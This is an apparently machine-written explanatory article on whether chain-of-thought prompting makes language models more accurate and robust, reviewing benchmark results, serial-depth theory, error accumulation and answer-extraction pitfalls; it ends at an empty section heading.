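# Chain-of-thought prompting in deployed systems: does asking a model to reason step by step make it more robust?

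## What chain-of-thought prompting is and what is claimed for it

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Researchers at Google introduced the technique under this name in January 2022. It raised scores on tests of arithmetic and logic by wide margins and took almost no effort to apply, and many software developers have since made it a standard part of their prompts. Higher test scores do not necessarily mean that their software is more dependable.

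### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes reasoning in these models as this same prediction, repeated. The software can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), in which case the same input should give the same output. It can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling), so two runs on the same question may end in different answers.

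The model starts from a prompt, which contains the question and any instructions or examples the developer has added. Under direct answering, the prompt leads the model to write the answer straight away, so the model has to work out the answer in the computation that produces the first few tokens. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes a series of steps, called the chain. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so by the time the model reaches its answer, its input includes the intermediate results.

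Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* with a problem about a juggler who has 16 balls, 50% of them golf balls. Every second golf ball is blue, and the task is to work out how many blue golf balls there are. The answer is 4. The researchers gave the problem to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, in several ways, three of which matter here.

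| Prompt | What the model receives | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question, then a few words announcing a number | 8 |
| Worked example | A solved problem about tennis balls, with its steps, then the question | 16 / 2 = 8 golf balls, 8 / 2 = 4 blue ones, so 4 |
| "Let's think step by step" | The question, then that sentence | 16 balls, so 8 golf balls, so 4 blue ones |

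The wrong answer, 8, is the number of golf balls, which is the result of the first of the two steps. Kojima and colleagues also tried giving the tennis-ball problem as an example with only its final answer, and GPT-3 still wrote 8, so here the example helped only when it included the steps. Researchers call a prompt with examples "few-shot" and a prompt without them "zero-shot". One juggling problem, picked to illustrate a paper, is no evidence that these prompts work in general.

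### The results of 2022

The evidence came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight solved problems, with steps written by hand, before each test question. They compared this with ordinary few-shot prompting, where the examples give only final answers. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that mostly take several steps, the accuracy of the largest version of Google's PaLM model rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The chain-of-thought gain, meaning accuracy with the chain minus accuracy with direct answering, was therefore 39 percentage points. The largest GPT-3 model rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and OpenAI's Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%.

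"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tests which part of the procedure improves scores. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answering and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.4% when the examples led it to print a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. The improvement therefore depended on writing the steps before the answer, since neither longer output nor steps placed afterward produced it. However, LaMDA was weak at these problems under every prompt, so the differences between its scores are limited evidence.

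The same paper reports many cases where the technique did nothing or did harm. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, a rough measure of a model's size) fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent chains that made no sense. On problems that take a single operation, the largest GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% and PaLM stayed at 94.1%, while on a set of multi-step problems from the same collection PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. The paper's account of when the technique helps is much more modest than the reputation the technique later acquired. An appendix suggests, as an intuition, that it helps most when the task is hard and needs several steps, when the model is large, and when a larger model alone would not do much better.

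Kojima and colleagues removed the worked examples and ran the model twice. The model first receives the question followed by "Let's think step by step" and writes a chain. It then receives everything so far plus a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and software takes the first number in the output. This last stage, called answer extraction, matters more than it sounds. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, the multi-step set on which PaLM had done well, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%. But the single sentence needed no tailoring to the task, which probably explains much of its spread.

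The step-by-step prompt did not help on everyday knowledge. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below chance, which suggests that the software was failing to find usable answers in the model's text. Switching to a plainer phrase for extracting the answer, with nothing else changed, put direct answering at 54.3% and step-by-step prompting at 52.3%.

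*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called self-consistency, which samples many chains for each question and returns the most common answer. It relies on correct chains tending to reach the same answer, even by different routes, while faulty chains tend to reach different ones. With 40 chains per question, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. More chains require more computation, though 5 or 10 capture most of the benefit, and the method needs answers that software can match against each other, such as numbers or option letters. In the same paper, on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, using a single chain instead of answering directly lowered PaLM's scores from 85.8% to 81.0% and from 84.8% to 79.1%. Self-consistency brought them to 88.4% and 86.3%, above direct answering,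 though this compares 40 chains with one direct answer.

The other development is the reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the resulting jump in performance to the end of 2024 and after. The training relies heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The 2022 figures all come from models without this training. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a reasoning model's prompt asks for what it already does.

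### Three claims in one

Published work outside the study of prompting tends to pass on the 2022 findings in a compressed form. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, describes the added sentence as "sufficient" to get a better-formed answer from a model. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), on checking programs that run on blockchains, states that step-wise prompting "can improve reliability". Each remark is background in a paper about something else, and neither is outrageous. But the published results for that sentence were accuracy scores on particular benchmarks with particular models, and "reliability" is a larger word than "accuracy". Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, warn against treating the technique as a "plug-and-play" module for robust reasoning.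 Someone who does treat it that way is relying on three claims at once:

1. The prompt raises average accuracy on most tasks.
2. The prompt keeps answers right when the input changes.
3. A gain found with one model on one task carries over to models and tasks that nobody has tested.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and they call for different evidence.

To test the claim about average accuracy, a tester has to run the same model with and without chain-of-thought prompting on a wide range of tasks, and extract answers in a way that treats both prompts fairly. Ten of the twelve benchmarks Kojima and colleagues used were arithmetic, symbol puzzles or logic puzzles, so a developer whose program sorts complaints or summarises letters learns little from the average.

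Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly under changes that should not matter, or changes that deployment will bring. A tester can make such changes on purpose, by putting new numbers into a word problem, adding an irrelevant sentence or reordering the options. These deliberate changes are called perturbations. Changes also happen without a tester's involvement, when users send questions that differ from the ones the developer tested. This is called distribution shift. In both cases, average accuracy can hide what happens to individual answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and a tester then rewords each one without changing its meaning and asks again. The results in this example are invented.

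| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 80% |
| New wording | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | 80% |

Accuracy is 80% under both wordings, even though four of the ten answers flipped. Questions 7 and 8 went from right to wrong, and questions 9 and 10 went from wrong to right. The model got only six questions right both times, and a quarter of its initially right answers became wrong when the questions were reworded. Another model might get the same eight questions right under both wordings and also score 80% twice. A person who sends question 7 in the new wording would notice the difference between these models, but a report that gives only the two percentages would not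 show it.

Testing the claim about changed inputs therefore requires comparing answers question by question. The tester has the model answer the original and changed versions of each question, both directly and with a chain of thought, then checks whether fewer answers go from right to wrong with the chain. If the model samples its tokens, some answers will change even when the question stays the same, so the tester also has to repeat the original questions to measure how often this happens.

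The 2022 papers contain little evidence about robustness to changed inputs. Both discuss robustness, but they mainly vary the prompt, by changing who wrote the worked examples or which sentence asks for the steps. For example, Kojima and colleagues got 78.7% on MultiArith with "Let's think step by step" and 57.5% with "Let's think". The closest test of changed inputs is an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name. The worked examples used two-word names. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM solved nearly all new two-word names but only 63% of four-word names. Direct answering failed altogether on the longer names. Chain-of-thought prompting was therefore much more accurate than direct answering on longer names but still got more than a third of them wrong, so outperforming direct answering is not enough to show robustness.

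Answers can also flip between prompts. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. Answering directly, text-davinci-002 correctly chose a child's room. With the added sentence, it wrote that the car would be in a child's room, that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and that the answer was therefore the house. A paired comparison, which runs both prompts on the same questions and counts the flips in each direction, would record this change from correct to incorrect, but the difference between the two prompts' average scores would not show it.

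The founding paper already contains a counterexample to the claim that gains carry over to untested models and tasks. With the same worked examples for CommonsenseQA, PaLM rose from 78.1% to 79.9%, while GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. On StrategyQA, PaLM gained 9 points and GPT-3 lost half a point. Wei and colleagues list this imperfect transfer as a limitation. To support the claim, someone would have to show that gains measured on one group of models and tasks predict the gains on a held-out group. Without that evidence, a developer has to run the paired comparison on the model and task at hand. Worked examples from one task can also fail to help as much on another. On MultiArith, Kojima and colleagues measured 88.2% with worked arithmetic examples and 27.0% with worked examples from CommonsenseQA.

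## What theory predicts about when written steps help

In the 2022 results, chains of thought helped most on problems with several steps and had little effect or did some harm on single-step problems. Theorists' explanation for this pattern starts with how a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, uses computation.

### A fixed amount of work per token

To produce each token, a transformer passes the text so far once through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but some problems need more successive operations than the layers can carry out in one pass. The model then has to store a partial result and continue from it in another pass. It can do this by writing the result down, because the tokens it writes become input to the first layer on the next pass.

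The serial depth of a problem is the number of steps that must be done in sequence because each depends on the one before. Take a list of 500 employees that gives each person's manager. Checking whether anyone on the list is called Ivanova has very little serial depth, because the model can compare all the names at once. Finding the manager four levels above Ivanova takes four lookups, each of which needs the name found by the previous one. A model that answers directly has to do all four within its layers. If it writes out a chain of thought, it can record the name after each lookup and do only one at a time.

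Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this capacity. They break a model's calculation into elementary operations and find the longest sequence of them between one written token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. The prompt's length hardly affects the bound. For the smallest model it is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so even a prompt of the maximum length adds only 120 operations. An elementary operation is something like adding two numbers, and a single lookup may take many, so 4,490 operations amount to far fewer than 4,490 steps of reasoning.

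Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and find that no open model that reasons in text scores above 17,000. The figure has grown slowly, and developers have added serial work mostly by having models write more. New designs could do long serial work without a written chain. A looped transformer runs the text through the same layers several times before it writes anything, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal numbers back in place of words. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be looped, though OpenAI's chief scientist has said its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

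Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the argument more general. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that very shallow circuits can handle, if it doesn't write a chain. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds substantially more on sequential problems.

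### A proof that some problems need steps

Earlier proofs that transformers with several layers cannot solve certain problems without a chain relied on unproven conjectures. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first proof that does not. Their task resembles the search for a manager's manager. The prompt contains L functions, written out as tables, and a list of query values w₁ to w_L. The model has to compute

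i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), and so on up to i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1}),

and then output i_L. Suppose the transformer has L layers and the prompt has n tokens. Each layer has H attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens, and each head handles d numbers stored with p bits. Chen and colleagues prove that the transformer cannot solve the task whenever

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

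The left side measures how much information a token can collect in one layer. If the prompt is long enough compared with that amount, L layers are too few for L dependent lookups. (The theorem also requires L to be very small compared with n.) The proof relies on the fact that a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In the hard prompts, the function that the model needs last comes first, so the tokens holding its table cannot use information from the query. A transformer of modest size can solve the task with L + 1 layers, or with a single layer if it writes L steps.

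The bound takes effect only at prompt lengths too large to exist. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, solves the inequality for n and gets a threshold of (Hdp)^(2^(4L)) tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and an Hdp of 57,344, so its threshold is about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, it is about 10^(10^77.8). The benchmark prompts in the same study are at most a few thousand tokens long. The number of layers is only part of the reason, because even a one-layer model with the 7B model's Hdp would have a threshold of around 10^76 tokens.

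The bound for single layers is much tighter. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one layer cannot compose two functions over n values if H(d + 1)p < n log n, a condition that tables with tens of thousands of entries can meet. But deployed models have dozens of layers, so although the proofs establish that the bottleneck exists and that writing steps removes it, they don't show where it occurs in any model in use.

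Kurtulush therefore treats the theorem as motivation, and did find that direct answering gets worse as problems need more steps that depend on earlier ones. That experiment cannot separate the benefit of storing intermediate results from the benefit of the extra computation each extra token adds. Printing dots in place of steps did not improve LaMDA's performance in a 2022 test, which is some evidence that storing results helps.

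### Errors in the chain

Every written step can also introduce a mistake. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out the simplest model of this, in which a chain has N steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and the answer is right only if every step is right. Accuracy is then (1 − ε)^N.

| Chance that a step is right | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
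|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Small improvements in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer chains. At 98% per step, a chain's chance of success falls to one half after about 34 steps, and at 99% after about 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) likewise argues that a barely visible gain in accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of task a model completes.

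Written steps allow more serial computation, but each one is another chance for error, so they can help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. Suppose a model answers an easy question directly with 95% accuracy, and a chain would take five steps at 98% each. The chain succeeds only about 90% of the time. On a ten-step problem that the model gets right only 15% of the time directly, a chain with the same accuracy per step succeeds about 82% of the time. These figures are invented, but GPT-3's results in 2022 followed the same pattern.

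The formula often underestimates how often real chains succeed, partly because models can correct themselves. If a model repairs half of its mistakes, 98% accuracy per step effectively becomes 99%, and a thirty-step chain succeeds 74% of the time instead of 55%. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes a direct test of this, in which researchers disturb a reasoning model's chain at set points and let the model continue. They found a trade-off between robustness and computation, and even a change of writing style could impair recovery.

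Many wrong steps also make no difference to the answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that reliability over a long text depends on a few decisive tokens. If only five steps out of thirty decide the answer, 98% accuracy per step gives 90% overall. On this account, accuracy falls more slowly than the formula implies, and it stops falling if longer texts add no further decisive points. The paper also reports that mistakes at these points differ from one sample to the next, which would explain why self-consistency works as well as it does.

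Dependence between steps can do harm as well. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, and a model was more likely to make a mistake when the text already contained its own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, though thinking before answering reduced it. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives an exponential decline in another way, but only by assuming a particular curve for the error rate, partly for mathematical convenience. Average accuracy per step is therefore not enough to predict how often a chain will end in the right answer.

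### When the steps share a rule

In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) offer a statistical explanation for why gains differ between problems with the same number of steps, a difference that serial depth and error accumulation do not explain. Their explanation applies to prompts with worked examples and predicts how many examples a model needs.

The theory describes a problem as a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A state might be a running total. Each of the T steps has its own table of probabilities, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of reaching each final state from each starting state. Every example contains the start and end states, and an example with written steps also contains the states in between. The theory assumes that the model counts what followed each state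 in the examples and chooses the most frequent outcome.

One rule of the kind used in the experiments adds 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise subtracts 2. After one step, the most likely outcome leads the other by 60 percentage points. After two steps, the most likely outcome is +2, at 64%, and the next is −1, at 32%, a lead of 32 points. The number of examples needed to identify the most likely outcome grows with one over the square of the lead, so finding it one step at a time takes fewer examples. Because both steps use the same rule, each example also provides two observations of it. When all T steps share a rule, the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T.

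When every step has a different rule, the model has to identify each rule separately and can't combine observations across steps. The 1/T saving disappears, and the requirement instead grows slowly with log T. Steps may still help if the leads within single steps are much larger than the lead from start to finish, but they aren't always larger. Wang, Dong and Lei construct one pair of tables where the smallest single-step lead is 0.4 and the start-to-finish lead is 0.24, and another where they are 0.2 and 0.28.

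Experiments tested the theory on two-step random rules, with between 8 and 60 examples in the prompt. Writing out the steps improved accuracy more when both steps used the same rule. With different rules, the improvement was smaller, and for some numbers of examples there was none. The same difference appeared in modular addition, where only the remainder after division counts. It also appeared in questions such as "the X-th largest city in the Y-th largest state", where the gain was larger if the question ranked both by population or both by area. These results support the direction of the prediction, but with only two steps per problem, they cannot show that the saving keeps growing with the number of steps, T.

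The theory doesn't cover prompts without examples, such as "Let's think step by step", or mistakes in carrying out a rule that the model has identified correctly. Developers probably face the theory's less favourable case more often, since reading a letter, finding the policy that applies and calculating a deadline are three different skills.

### How far a changed input can move the answer

The work so far concerns accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, turn to robustness and ask how far a perturbation of the input can move the output of a chain. They represent the question as a vector x, a list of numbers, and the perturbation as a small vector δ added to it. The chain is one function applied K times, hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x), starting from h₀ = 0. Their central assumption, Lipschitz continuity, limits how much the function can magnify a difference:

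‖f(h₁, x₁) − f(h₂, x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖h₁ − h₂‖ + C‖x₁ − x₂‖.

Here γ limits how much of a difference in the previous state carries over, and C limits how strongly a difference in the question enters at each step. They also assume that γ is below 1. After K steps, the outputs for the original and the perturbed question then differ by at most

(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) · ‖δ‖,

where A is the largest possible ratio between the difference after one step and the perturbation. If the answer stays the same as long as the outputs differ by no more than R, then even an endless chain tolerates any perturbation up to R(1 − γ)/C.

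Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer chains dampen perturbations, but their definitions imply that the bound on a perturbation's effect rises with each step. Both runs start from the same state, so after one step they differ by at most C‖δ‖, and A cannot be larger than C. The bound then rises because the altered question enters again at every step. With A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, it is 1.5 times the perturbation after one step, 1.75 times after two and 1.875 times after three, approaching 2. Under these assumptions, a chain of any length still magnifies a perturbation by at most C/(1 − γ). The paper also concludes that no chain is long enough to remove a perturbation's effect, but this does not follow, since an upper bound does not rule out that the output stays the same.

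The assumptions are also a poor match for written chains. Tokens are discrete, so a tiny change in the input may leave an "8" in place or turn it into a "9", which changes everything after it. Estimates of γ from real models ranged from 0.014 to 0.896, all below 1, but they came from fitting the same formula. For linear self-attention, a simplified transformer, the bound guarantees less tolerance when the input and internal vectors are larger.

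Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three difficult benchmarks, using between 11 and 29 prompts for each combination, and measured how much the answers to each question varied. Answers varied less as chains grew longer, levelling off within the 16 steps they requested. But they varied the instructions rather than the questions, and did not compare the results with direct answering. Low variation also doesn't show that the answers were correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every prompt.

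### From the task to the prompt

Theory is most useful for identifying which tasks are likely to benefit from written steps. A developer can list the operations a task requires and check which ones depend on the results of others. Deciding whether a message is a complaint involves few dependent operations. Calculating a refund after a discount, a partial return and a currency conversion involves more, so writing out the steps is likely to help a model that does not already reason before it answers.

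No theorem establishes whether a particular prompt will help a model with a given task. The proofs about what transformers can solve with a chain show that suitable parameters exist, not that training found them or that a given instruction makes the model use them. Zhao and colleagues account for training with a bound that relates errors on new data to its distance from the training data, but someone still has to measure that distance. The error rate per step also depends on what users send. If a model is right 98% of the time per step on a developer's test questions but only 95% on real ones, the accuracy of a ten-step chain falls from 82% to 60% under the simple formula. The developer can find this out only by running the model on real inputs.

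## Comparisons with direct answering on standard benchmarks

The number of dependent steps in a task roughly predicts how much chain-of-thought prompting will help. It should help a lot with calculation and formal logic, but little with questions that mostly require knowledge. Comparisons with direct answering on many benchmarks have since matched this prediction fairly well. Researchers have also found tasks where the prompt seriously hurts performance, which the number of steps would not have predicted. One researcher at first reported harm that turned out to be a scoring error.

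### Gains by type of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *To CoT or not to CoT?* From all 4,642 papers at three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, they selected the 110 that tested the same model on the same dataset with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Those papers contain 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, including commonsense questions, text classification and translation, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without it.

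Published results are a biased sample, since researchers choose which tasks to try and which results to print. Sprague and colleagues therefore also ran their own experiments, with 14 models on 20 datasets. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama, all current in mid-2024. These are the averages across models when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Type of task | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
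|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" covers questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference, such as murder mysteries and passages from a law school admission test. The mathematics average understates the benefit for plain calculation because it includes graduate-level science questions on which the models scored close to chance under both prompts. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems from the 2022 papers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 18.5% with direct answering and 85.4% with chain-of-thought prompting.

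The 4.2-point gain on knowledge questions also comes mostly from mathematics. A large part of that category is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Sprague and colleagues split its questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. On the rest, the two prompts were almost equally accurate, and the researchers found no feature that predicted which non-mathematical questions chain-of-thought prompting would help with.

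An equals sign is a useful way to detect calculation after the model has responded. Because the sign often appears only in the response, a developer can't rely on it to decide which questions should get a chain-of-thought prompt. The developer can sort questions by subject in advance, though this is less precise.

For the direct-answering baseline, Sprague and colleagues told the model to give its answer at once and checked that it did so within the first 60 characters. But they note that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write out steps by default when they receive a reasoning problem. The gains in the table therefore measure what a model loses when a developer forbids the steps. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt that neither requests nor forbids them would probably help less.

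### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why chains of thought help with mathematics and logic. In one of their examples, Courtney says that 48 people attended an event, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. Planning means turning the story into an equation, x × 1.2 = 48, and execution means solving it to get 40.

In the experiment, models first wrote a formal plan, as a short Python program for word problems or a set of logical formulas for logic puzzles. They then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, ordinary software executed the plan. On many datasets, most of the improvement came from working through the plan in writing rather than from having one, so the chain mainly helps models keep track of intermediate results, as the theory of serial depth implies. Software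 usually did this even better. Sprague and colleagues call chain-of-thought prompting a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

They propose using the prompt selectively. A system would answer directly when a task involves no calculation or formal logic, which avoids the computation needed to generate a chain, and would use a program for calculations where one is available. They also question the small gains on other tasks, because a chain uses more computation than a direct answer. A fair test would allow direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several differently worded prompts.

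This proposal is sound for averages, but the averages hide large differences between models and prompt formats. One of the soft-reasoning datasets asks models to assign people to tasks based on a story about them. With chain-of-thought prompting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 63.2% to 80.4% on it, while Microsoft's Phi-3 Small fell from 61.6% to 47.2%. The format of the prompt mattered just as much. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 6.4 points when the prompt contained no worked example and raised it by 35.6 points when it contained one, perhaps because the example made the last step clearer.

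Later work supports the main pattern. In their 2026 survey, Anand and colleagues still list arithmetic, symbolic manipulation and logical deduction among the tasks where chain-of-thought prompting often helps, though they rely largely on the 2022 papers for this. They also warn that gains are hard to compare across evaluations, because a higher score may reflect a benchmark's structure rather than better reasoning. New measurements, such as those Kurtulush made in 2026, are more useful here.

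### Gains by serial depth

Kurtulush tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, three open models from 2024 that do not reason at length unless prompted. The five benchmarks were GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, MMLU, the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HumanEval, which tests the writing of short Python functions. Each model answered 800 questions per benchmark, or all 164 for HumanEval, with both the direct and the chain-of-thought prompt. Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, which left no room for working, while chains of thought could run to 2,048. The computing cost less than five dollars, so nearly any developer could afford similar tests.

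| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% to 91.1% (+68.0) | 13.8% to 73.6% (+59.9) | 39.9% to 93.8% (+53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8% to 84.3% (+67.5) | 4.7% to 63.3% (+58.6) | 31.9% to 87.3% (+55.4) |
| MMLU | 74.1% to 78.7% (+4.6) | 68.8% to 71.3% (+2.5) | 82.0% to 84.4% (+2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% to 90.5% (0.0) | 82.2% to 85.5% (+3.3) | 94.5% to 95.2% (+0.8) |
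| HumanEval | 74.4% to 45.7% (−28.7) | 51.8% to 61.0% (+9.1) | 62.2% to 85.4% (+23.2) |

Each cell gives accuracy with direct answering, then with chain-of-thought prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy on mathematics by 54 to 68 points, and the gains persisted on a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the gains were 0 to 4.6 points.

Kurtulush publicly registered the hypotheses before most of the data came in, and one of them failed. Kurtulush had predicted that direct answering would do at least as well as chain-of-thought prompting on MMLU, because written steps would add noise to questions that don't need step-by-step work, but all three models did slightly better with chain-of-thought prompting. ARC-Challenge was a weak test of the same idea, since the models already answer 82% to 95% of the questions correctly and have little room to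 improve. Some of the questions may also have been in their training data.

The most useful result compares problems within a benchmark. Kurtulush estimated the serial depth of each problem by counting equations for MATH and calculator steps for GSM8K. Here are the results for Qwen 32B:

| | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, direct answering | 45.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 15.4% |
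| MATH, chain of thought | 88.3% | 88.4% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| GSM8K, direct answering | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

Direct answering gets much worse with depth, while accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting falls by only about five points. The serial-depth account implies this pattern, and differences in format or subject between benchmarks can't explain it, since all the problems in a row come from one benchmark. But longer problems may also be harder in other ways, and the last GSM8K column contains only 14 problems, so its 7.1% represents a single correct answer.

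Code is the exception, with effects ranging from a loss of 28.7 points for the smallest model to a gain of 23.2 for the largest. Kurtulush treats the loss as real but unexplained. Unlike in the other comparisons, direct answers could be up to 256 tokens long, so this one compares writing code immediately with explaining first and then coding. The direct scores also look odd, since Qwen 7B got 74.4% and the much larger Qwen 32B only 62.2%. Output limits or formatting may still be distorting these figures, as they did in an earlier draft.

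### Errors in reading the answer

An answer-extraction error made chain-of-thought prompting appear to lower scores substantially on MMLU and ARC-Challenge in the first draft of Kurtulush's paper, released in May 2026. The draft called this result a "sign reversal". The extraction program took the first standalone capital letter from A to D in the model's output. This works for a direct answer, which is usually just a letter, but a chain of thought may begin with "Option A describes evaporation" and go through the alternatives before settling on C. In such cases, the program recorded A and marked the question wrong. The drop disappeared once the program looked for the model's last stated answer instead.

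A second error exaggerated the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. HumanEval's scoring software runs the code that the model wrote, but the version used for an intermediate draft failed to remove a formatting marker left at the end of some outputs. Python treats this marker as a syntax error, so correct programs crashed. Qwen 32B scored 15.9% with direct answering instead of 62.2%, which would have made the chain-of-thought gain almost 70 points instead of 23.2. After both errors were corrected, the number of statistically significant differences fell from 15 out of 15 to 9.

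The second error seems to remain in part of the final version. In its breakdown of HumanEval by depth, the direct-answering scores average 15.9% when weighted by the number of problems, which is the old figure. The breakdown is therefore not reliable evidence about code, although the ones for GSM8K and MATH match their corrected totals.

Neither mistake was unusual. Kojima and colleagues had a similar problem in 2022, when changing the phrase used to extract answers removed an apparent 42-point gain on StrategyQA. Sprague and colleagues tailored their extraction software to each model and dataset, and it still failed to find an answer in up to 15% of outputs. In their results, Llama 2 7B scores 8.3% with direct answering on a set of logic questions with three possible answers, where guessing would score about 33%. Some of the 39-point gain that chain of thought appears to give there must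 come from fixing whatever pushed the direct answers so far below chance.

Chain-of-thought and direct prompts produce answers in very different formats, so an extraction error rarely affects both equally. The resulting bias can easily exceed the gains of one to four points found on knowledge, soft-reasoning and commonsense questions. Anyone comparing the prompts should read a sample of the outputs and count extraction errors separately for each prompt. These errors also matter in deployed systems, because if the software that receives a model's output extracts the wrong letter, the user gets the wrong answer even when the reasoning was good.

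### Tasks where thinking also hurts people

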